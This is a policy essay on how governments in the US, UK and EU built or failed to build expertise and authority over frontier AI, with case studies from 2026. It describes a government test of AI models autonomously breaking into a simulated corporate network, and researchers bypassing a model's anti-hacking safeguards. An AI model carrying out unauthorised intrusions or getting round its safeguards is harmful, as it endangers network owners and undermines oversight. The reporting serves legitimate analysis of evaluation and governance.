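In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett correctly predicted that people would notice the danger, but his reasons for expecting strong rules look weaker. He argued in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that societies usually overregulate technology, and wrote that he could hardly name a clearly underregulated one. Soares would presumably have named gain-of-function research, and the mortgage securities that helped cause the 2008 crisis are another candidate. Barnett had also expected governments to tighten the rules, but for more than a year after the Paris summit, many lost interest in restraining the models while the models kept improving.

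Aschenbrenner's timetable has held up better than his account of how attention would grow. He predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and many scientists and executives did become alarmed in 2026. But he expected attention to keep growing from its 2023 level and didn't foresee the retreat of 2025. By autumn 2026, officials still hadn't reached the consensus he predicted. The president dismissed the danger in September, then accepted guardrails in November. If Covid is a good guide, officials could reach a consensus within weeks, though probably only after something worse than the break-in.

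Some of Soares's readers were too pessimistic about warnings themselves. In 2022, one commenter reported that a prediction market gave only a 7 percent chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take AI risk more seriously by 2028. The OpenAI break-in looks very much like such an event, at least for the leaders of the top AI companies.

### The danger of a half-awake government

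Most advocates of regulation assume that a government that knows more about AI will behave more safely. Some people who work on AI risk doubt this and think that alerting governments to the danger could make things worse before it makes them better.

Officials who haven't thought much about superintelligence will mostly leave AI to the companies, though they may still slow it down by accident with rules about jobs, children or data centres. If they learn that advanced AI could decide the next war, but don't take seriously the possibility that nobody will be able to control it, they would have good reason to pay for more chips, waive environmental rules and treat every delay as helping China. Only officials who believed both that AI could decide a war and that it might be uncontrollable would see that winning the race might not help them.

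The early history of nuclear weapons gives some support to the view that governments can notice a new danger and still fail to respond in time. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. American and Soviet leaders knew how destructive the bomb was, but they feared each other more, and the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

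Something similar may have happened with AI in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly good model. Kraus recounts that an influential Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The talk in Washington was more about winning than about safety, and Trump attached a condition about China even to his remark about guardrails. A warning shot could have the same effect. If an AI system attacked the power grid, some officials would conclude that the country needed more powerful AI to defend itself.

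How much this should worry advocates depends on what would happen if governments paid little attention. AI companies were already racing each other under those conditions, so inattention isn't very safe either. Governments also can't forget what they learned in 2026, but advocates can still influence which part of the argument officials hear first. A briefing that dwells on how powerful AI will become, and leaves the problem of controlling it for the last page, may persuade a minister to build it faster.

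## Whether governments can gain technical expertise on AI

A minister who takes AI seriously still needs people who can tell what a particular model can do. Officials can hire experts, buy computers and require companies to report what they are building, so someone who thinks governments understand AI badly could try to improve them instead of giving up on them. Soares, by contrast, judged governments by their performance during Covid, as if their competence were more or less fixed.

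### Building expertise early

The most direct approach is to place specialists in government. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service started a similar programme for AI in 2022. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon, and critics complained that a donor worried about catastrophic risk was choosing the experts who would advise Congress. Congress could avoid this problem by paying for its own experts. It used to have an Office of Technology Assessment, with a budget of about $20 million a year, but closed it in 1995.

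Forethought recommends that the US government also learn to use AI. It expects the government's lag behind private companies, which it calls the AI adoption gap, to widen. Companies that use AI well earn money and experience that help them use it better, while agencies struggle with old computers, scattered data and slow purchasing rules. The Defense Department has accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies most likely to regulate AI are probably further behind than the federal total suggests.

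An agency with good AI tools could test new models faster or monitor export controls more closely. But it could also install a system that someone had tampered with, or come to depend on the companies it was supposed to oversee. Forethought therefore favours measures that make adoption faster and safer, such as paying technical staff more. One of its main worries is that a government will neglect AI for years and then rush to adopt it after a crisis.

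Forethought also wants people to prepare for the possibility that the federal government becomes largely ineffective. They might then need private or foreign substitutes for some of its functions, or have to work directly with AI companies on safety. This makes the developer-centred strategy a fallback in case the state fails, which people can prepare while still trying to prevent that failure.

A third idea is to collect information now so that governments can write good rules later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments don't have to choose between regulating AI today and leaving it to the market. They can require companies to report on their models, protect employees who reveal dangers, build their own testing capacity and write definitions that officials can update quickly. Winter and Bullock think these measures would cost taxpayers some money but hardly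 burden companies, so optimists and pessimists about AI should both support them.

That is too hopeful, because people who fear the government more than they fear AI may not want the government to learn more about AI. The United States has already tried part of this plan. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made the reports routine.

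### Is there time?

The main objection to all these proposals is that they are slow. Agencies have to find money, recruit people and give them security clearances, and the new staff then need time to learn how government works. If AI starts improving itself in 2027, as Jack Clark thinks it might, an agency that Congress sets up next year could still be hiring then.

Winter and Bullock treat the same delay as a reason to start sooner. Suppose that a government needs two years to build a good testing team, and that an unmistakable warning comes one year before the danger. A government that waits for the warning will be a year late. A government that starts today will be ready if the danger is more than two years away, and will have half a team if the danger comes in one year.

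This is a good reply to anyone who wants to wait for more evidence. It is a less convincing reply to MIRI, which wants governments to stop the most dangerous work. A government with limited time and political attention might do better to use them for a crude rule it can enforce now than for experts who will be ready later. But even a crude rule needs some experts, because companies will argue about which models it covers.

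Two years may also be too pessimistic. Britain had a working team in not much more than one.

### How Britain built its institute

The UK AISI began in 2023 as a well-funded taskforce with unusually strong political support. Its first chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. By May 2024, it had about 30 technical researchers, had published its first tests of leading models and had released Inspect, free software for testing AI. It now has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

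Pay was an obstacle, since AI companies often offer several times a civil servant's salary. The AI Security Institute couldn't match them, but it narrowed the gap by adding a "technical talent allowance" to base salaries. One advertisement for research scientists offered £125,000 to £135,000 at the most senior of three levels, of which only £68,770 was base salary. At the most junior level, the allowance was at least half of the total.

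The institute also needed help with hiring rules, because British civil servants normally have to win their jobs in open competition, which can take months. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the regulator approved exceptions for the institute, with safeguards such as publishing every exception above a certain grade. The Commission considered this pilot successful and has extended the approach to other organizations.

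The UK's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Security vetting is harder to speed up, because the ordinary levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs vetting, but a researcher who has just moved to the UK may have to wait years before seeing the most sensitive intelligence.

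In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products another part of the government is testing, will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

The institute's access to models has improved but still depends on the companies' goodwill. The institute is a directorate of the science department and can't order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given it anything close to pre-release access. By November 2026, OpenAI was letting it test an unreleased model with the safeguards switched off, the kind of access evaluators most want.

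### The Zero Energy test

The institute used that access to test whether OpenAI's models could break into a company's network without human help. It built a simulated network called Zero Energy for an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of British intelligence, reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the institute had left a weak route for the models to find in earlier tests but planted none this time.

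GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an equipment fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run.

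The conditions favoured the attacker in some ways and not in others, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains:

- The models ran without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The network had automated defences, but no security staff were watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login credentials.
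- The network was smaller than most companies', with no cloud systems or real users, so it offered fewer ways in but was easier to search.
- The models had no internet access.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but it might still fail sometimes under the same conditions. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be *p*¹², which falls below 5 percent when *p* is less than about 0.78. So the test is good evidence that the model would succeed at least three times out of four against a network like this one. The test didn't measure how often the model could get past an alert security team.

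The test is mostly encouraging evidence of the British state's technical expertise. Government researchers designed an experiment that the companies took seriously, and they published their own mistake along with the results. They also saw the models do something they hadn't seen before, which was to form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools instead of only reusing known ones. The institute concluded that its results supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest rating for cyber danger. That makes the institute one of the few bodies outside the companies able to check such a rating.

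But the institute had badly overestimated how long its test would stay useful. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time they tried. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". In April, the best model had only just managed a much easier network with a planted route. If a new test takes five months to build and models improve this quickly, even a well-funded institute will often be using tests that are out of date.

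The timing also shows how little power the institute has. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model on 17 November, and the results became public on 1 December. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for some users. It may well have done so without the institute's tests, because its own staff had already given the model the top rating.

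The institute's warnings do reach the prime minister. In a letter to Andy Burnham on 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day, Burnham's office published the letter, and he repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted a G20 agreement in 2027. His government already had an adviser from the institute, Jade Leung, who was named security adviser to the AI Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

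### CAISSI's troubles

In November 2023, at almost the same time, the Biden administration announced an American counterpart with a similar purpose, the AI Safety Institute. It soon had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and in late 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model jointly with the British institute before the model's release. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and told it to focus on standards and national security. It kept testing models, though, and that autumn it published a detailed evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, so American officials could evidently do this work.

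By November 2026, CAISSI was in a much worse state. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that CAISSI received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's funding. In April, the government had hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and nobody had held the post permanently since. The head of CAISSI's parent institute was running it alongside their main job.

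CAISSI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress started asking why. Officials may still have been testing systems and sharing the results privately, but outsiders can no longer check the quality of the work, and researchers who care about publishing will have less reason to join.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to rule out, because Congress can't easily tell who approved what. The former officials didn't describe any findings that had been altered.

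Others think closeness to Trump could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience partly supports this, since Hogarth's access to the prime minister helped the taskforce hire quickly and get cooperation from other departments. Even an independent evaluator is not much use if no senior official listens to it. But Hogarth's access was public, and the taskforce had £100 million from the start. CAISSI has so far lost some of its independence without any announced increase in its budget.

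CAISSI may also lose staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the government planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISSI. The three experts might influence more decisions there than they could at the Commerce Department, but their departure would leave a small agency with less expertise.

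This matters more because the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department much harder work. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so its lobbying doesn't explain the small budget. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now.

### The EU AI Office

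The European Union passed a law first and then hired experts to enforce it. The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act. By 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists, but only a minority worked on the safety of the most advanced models.

Hiring was harder than in London. The office recruited many of its technology specialists as contract agents on the EU's standard pay scales, and they generally had to be citizens of a member state. To make up for its lack of testers, the office offered contracts worth about €9 million to outside organizations to help it assess dangers such as loss of control of AI and the use of AI to develop biological weapons. It can also consult a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts.

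The office does have legal powers that its British and American counterparts lack. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models itself and fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that refused to cooperate with the UK AISI would risk some embarrassment but no legal penalty.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
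|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Roughly $80 million a year, more than 100 technical staff | $10 million a year | More than 125 staff in 2025, of all kinds |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can require it by law |
| Penalties | None | None | Large fines |
| Main weakness | Companies could stop cooperating | Little money, no permanent head | Depends on outsiders for much of its testing |

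The rest of the AI Act has fallen behind schedule. The code of practice for general-purpose models was due in May 2025 and came out in July. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the national authorities that would enforce the law. Companies were waiting for technical standards on how to comply with the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but the standards bodies were badly behind. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying these rules from August 2026 until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and the member states both backed a delay.

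The late standards support the view that the EU passed a law too complicated for it to carry out, but politics also contributed to the delay. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the Act. A government determined to keep its timetable could have issued simpler guidance of its own. The late standards gave the Commission a respectable reason for a delay that many companies already wanted.

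### How American agencies carried out their orders

An earlier American case makes it easier to tell inability from lack of interest. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University studied whether federal agencies had carried out three AI policies: two executive orders that Trump signed in 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers divided the policies into 45 requirements and searched public records for signs that agencies had met each one.

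Researchers could verify fewer than 40 percent of the steps that government agencies were required to take on AI. Nearly half of the agencies they checked hadn't published the required list of their uses of AI, though some of them clearly used it. About 88 percent of the agencies that should have published a plan for regulating AI in their field hadn't. These figures may somewhat overstate the failures, since an agency could have done the work without publishing it. But publishing a list is among the easiest tasks a government could set itself, and the researchers saw the failures as a sign of weak state capacity. They blamed a lack of resources and of senior officials responsible for the work.

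The results for Biden's 2023 order look very different. Researchers at Stanford counted 150 requirements in it, many with deadlines of less than a year. After 90 days, they reported swift progress, though they couldn't confirm all of it from public documents. In October 2024, the White House announced that agencies had completed all of the more than 100 actions due in the first year and hired more than 250 AI specialists.

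The two scores aren't comparable, because outsiders calculated the first and the White House announced the second. Many tasks in the 2023 order also involved writing a report or guidance, which an agency can finish without changing much. Even so, the improvement was too large to be only a result of how it was measured. The agencies were mostly the same as in 2022, but they now had deadlines, a White House council that checked on them, and permission to hire AI specialists without the usual competition.

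Much of this didn't last. In early 2025, after Trump had revoked the order, his administration dismissed thousands of recently hired federal workers, who had less legal protection than longer-serving ones, and closed 18F, a team that built software for other agencies. These cuts drove away many of the technical experts the government had recruited, though the administration kept the chief AI officers and the lists of AI uses. In December 2025, it started recruiting again, announcing a new Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists who would each serve for about two years.

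### Ability or choice

National ability explains very little of the difference between Britain and the United States. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and the UK AISI has hired some of its best people from them. Money isn't the obstacle either. Raising CAISSI's budget to the British level would cost about $70 million a year, or about 0.001 percent of federal spending:

$70 million / $7 trillion = 0.00001

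Political choices explain more of the difference between the British and American institutes. British governments made exceptions to their own rules on pay and recruitment, and their institute has now operated under at least three prime ministers from two parties. The American institute has had three names, and two of its directors left in 2026 alone. The government fired the first of them within days, though nothing about American bureaucracy required it to.

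But Britain's circumstances made its choice easier. The United States can influence AI through its own companies, export controls and military contracts. Britain has fewer such levers, so expertise is one of its few ways to gain influence. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as keeping the country in touch with the United States and China while having to act carefully as calls for regulation grow. If Britain passed a strict law, companies might be less willing to share unreleased models, unless the law required them to. The institute's success so far is therefore stronger evidence that a government can learn about AI when the companies want it to than when they don't.

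In Europe, inability explains somewhat more of the lack of expertise. The Commission wanted experts, but its pay scales and citizenship rules kept many of them out, and it couldn't write technical standards while researchers were still working out how to measure AI's risks. It could have changed the pay and citizenship rules, as Britain did, but no government could have produced the missing science just by deciding to.

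The British institute has the same problem, as it acknowledged in its letter to Burnham. Its researchers can show that a model can break into a network, because a break-in is easy to recognize. Nobody yet knows how to show that a much more powerful system would be safe, so a regulator that required such proof would have to refuse permission or lower its standard, however many experts it hired.

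## How the US government has used its power over AI companies

In 2026 the US government had more power over frontier AI than understanding of it, whereas Britain's testers understand the technology but can't stop a release. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, but US officials could already blacklist a supplier, restrict an export or ask a company to delay a release. There were few settled rules for taking any of these steps with an AI developer.

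| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Power it used | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk | Two procurement laws | Its AI might fail during a military operation | Courts struck down one label and upheld the other |
| 2 June | Ordered a voluntary review of new models | Executive order | Cybersecurity | Leading companies agreed to take part |
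| 12 June | Barred foreigners from Anthropic's two best models | Export controls | Someone had got around one model's safeguards | Both models returned on 1 July |
| 26 June | Had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 | None, only a request | National security | Officials approved a broad release on 8 July |
| 31 July | Completed the rules for the voluntary review | The June order | Cybersecurity | The rules were still secret in November |

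### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, started using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), but Anthropic refused.

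On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

The department's main worry was that Claude might stop working when soldiers needed it. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people relying on it.

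The courts disagreed, partly because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. She called the government's evidence "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

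On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails, and the majority decided that this didn't require a bad motive. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, rather than for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion, such as sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of their legal position.

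Nothing in this dispute suggests that the Pentagon couldn't do its job. An army has good reason not to depend on software whose maker might object to a mission, and it can buy from someone else. But that doesn't explain why contractors shouldn't use Claude for non-military work. Hegseth also said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. In *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the law firm Wiley found this hard to reconcile with his other statements. The ban was so broad that it looks more like punishment than caution, so the problem was mainly the Pentagon's trustworthiness.

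### The June order

Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a review of new models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help select. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

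Under another clause, that part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing, and Just Security pointed out that the order cited no law that would have allowed it anyway. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* was more positive, arguing that a government test able to show when a model had become dangerous would be a good basis for a mandatory system later.

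The order set no deadline for telling a developer whether its model was covered. It also tested only for hacking ability, so a model that was good at designing biological viruses or escaping control might not qualify. Despite these gaps, a government that had promised to leave AI alone was now willing to examine it.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while only a few trusted organizations could use Mythos. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models the next day.

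At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He said the bypass made Fable usable as a cyberweapon. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company later tested, including the much weaker Claude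 Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other researchers could repeat the comparison.

The legal basis was also new. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called it plausible and noted that officials had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. They sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it immediately needs a licence for something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners from everywhere. And someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but not the model's weights, so it isn't clear that anything has been exported. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough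 of those answers. But in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

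On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had requested this, and OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a developer that refused a request. Officials approved a broad release twelve days later. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI objected to this process becoming "the long-term default". The delay makes it less likely that the June action was purely a vendetta against Anthropic, because the government also held back a company it got on with much better.

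### A framework that only some companies have read

Unlike the policy on virus research, the White House's framework was finished on time, dated 31 July, a day before the deadline. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies went over it with officials on 4 August and agreed to it, but the government wouldn't publish it.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some details from people briefed on the meeting. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. That is strange for a policy about dangerous hacking tools, since the government let Fable return partly because of its filters, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its filters.

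Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October, officials told it that they would withhold all 30 records they had found, which ran to 60 pages and included the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). They cited exemptions for classified information, for material that other laws protect, and for internal deliberations.

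Some secrecy makes sense, since foreign spies could benefit from knowing the exact level of hacking ability that worries the NSA. But the government could keep its tests secret and still publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can appeal. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the current arrangement favours the big companies that have read the rules. Semafor's milder explanation was that there wasn't yet much to hide. The undefined terms fit that explanation and suggest that officials hadn't worked out how to judge a model. That would be a failure of ability, and refusing to show the public even unfinished rules is also a failure of trustworthiness.

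### Fast action or arbitrary power

The best defence of the government is that, given what officials knew on 12 June, waiting looked more dangerous than acting. Anthropic had released a very capable model three days earlier, and Amazon, which would lose money if Anthropic did badly, had reported that the model's safeguards could be bypassed. Nobody could be sure over a weekend how much further the bypass went. A mistaken decision to wait would have given criminals days to attack hospitals and banks, while a mistaken decision to act would have left customers without a product for a few weeks. The FAA faced a similar choice after the first 737 MAX crash and let the planes keep flying. The Commerce Department used the only quick legal tool it had, then lifted the controls within three weeks, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.

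Even some critics accept part of this. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes the year's interventions as frantic improvisation rather than malice.

People who had opposed regulation thought their fears had been confirmed. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls a warning in early June that the "voluntary" order would create involuntary licensing, and cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. RANE, which analyses political risk for businesses, thought the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to build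 its own AI.

Supporters of regulation were often just as angry. Anthropic repeated that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of every serious attempt at reviewable AI oversight, argued that the shutdown had not improved safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the "worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release. Under a normal licensing system, Anthropic would have known beforehand what Fable had to withstand.

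The Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism. It points out that under secret rules, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay one company while approving a competitor his family had invested in. It doesn't claim that either has happened. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

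Leicht expects the pressure to become harder to see. Once the NSA gets every new model first, officials won't need to ban anything, because they can delay a release by taking longer over their tests or returning a call a few days late. He thinks people who fear AI and people who want it used everywhere should both oppose this, since they agree that the security agencies aren't up to the job.

An emergency can excuse the lack of procedure on 12 June, and perhaps the request to OpenAI two weeks later, but it can't explain why the rules were still secret in November. It also doesn't easily explain why officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, or why Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon.

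### Experts without authority

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both the United States and China, the officials who best understand frontier models can't make decisions about them, while those who can make decisions lack the expertise to evaluate the models. This "expertise-authority gap", as the paper calls it, is an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In the United States, CAISI knows the most about testing but can only make recommendations. The NSA and the Commerce Department's export control officials have real power, but their agencies weren't designed to judge AI models.

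The idea fits the June case well. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic says CAISSI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them "extraordinarily strong". If they thought that about the old ones before 12 June, officials either didn't ask them or overruled them. If they reached that view only afterwards, the government withdrew the model before its own experts had finished assessing the safeguards. Neither possibility shows that the United States lacked the expertise, only that officials hadn't arranged to use it before acting.

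The June order may even have widened the gap. The NSA director decides which models it covers after consulting a list of officials, none of whom are from the Commerce Department. This is reasonable for cybersecurity, since the NSA has excellent hackers, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a model might deceive its developers.

The gap is much smaller in one part of the government, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons. The officials there who understood the danger were also responsible for dealing with it. Since April 2024, the agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. It then helped the company develop a filter.

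But the gap can't explain everything the government did. Better advice from CAISSI might have prevented the withdrawal of Fable, or led officials to give a week's notice to fix the filter instead. It wouldn't have made them publish their rules or give a company they disliked the same treatment as its competitors.

### Export controls on chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, has had much more practice with AI chips. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell the most powerful ones to China. The main limit is a score, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Under the 2023 version of the rules, a chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence, and so do some weaker ones. Nvidia's H100 is far above this limit, and the H20, which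 Nvidia designed for China, is below it:

H100: 990 × 16 = about 15,800

H20: 148 × 16 = about 2,400

The controls have had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and not money. But smugglers have got around them on a large scale. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At a rough price of $25,000 each, those would be worth:

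140,000 × $25,000 = $3.5 billion

That is about 18 times the yearly budget of BIS, which was then $191 million and covered controls on every kind of product, from chips to aircraft parts. A single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, although much of the smuggling went through Malaysia and Singapore. Congress raised the budget to $235 million for 2026. BIS clearly lacked the capacity to enforce its controls, though Congress could have fixed this years earlier for very little money.

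The changes in policy are harder to blame on a lack of staff. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set different chip limits for different groups of countries and put the weights of the most advanced models under export control. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before companies had to comply, and promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possible replacements, from stricter licensing worldwide to controls aimed only at places where smuggling was common.

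The administration also changed its mind about Nvidia's H20 chip. In April 2025, it used "is informed" letters, the same tool it later used against Anthropic, to stop Nvidia from selling the chip to China without a licence. In July it said it would grant the licences. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. A share of the revenue doesn't reduce any danger a chip poses to national security, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The deal also raises a question about the government's trustworthiness, because it gave the government a financial reason to approve sales that it was supposed to judge on security grounds.

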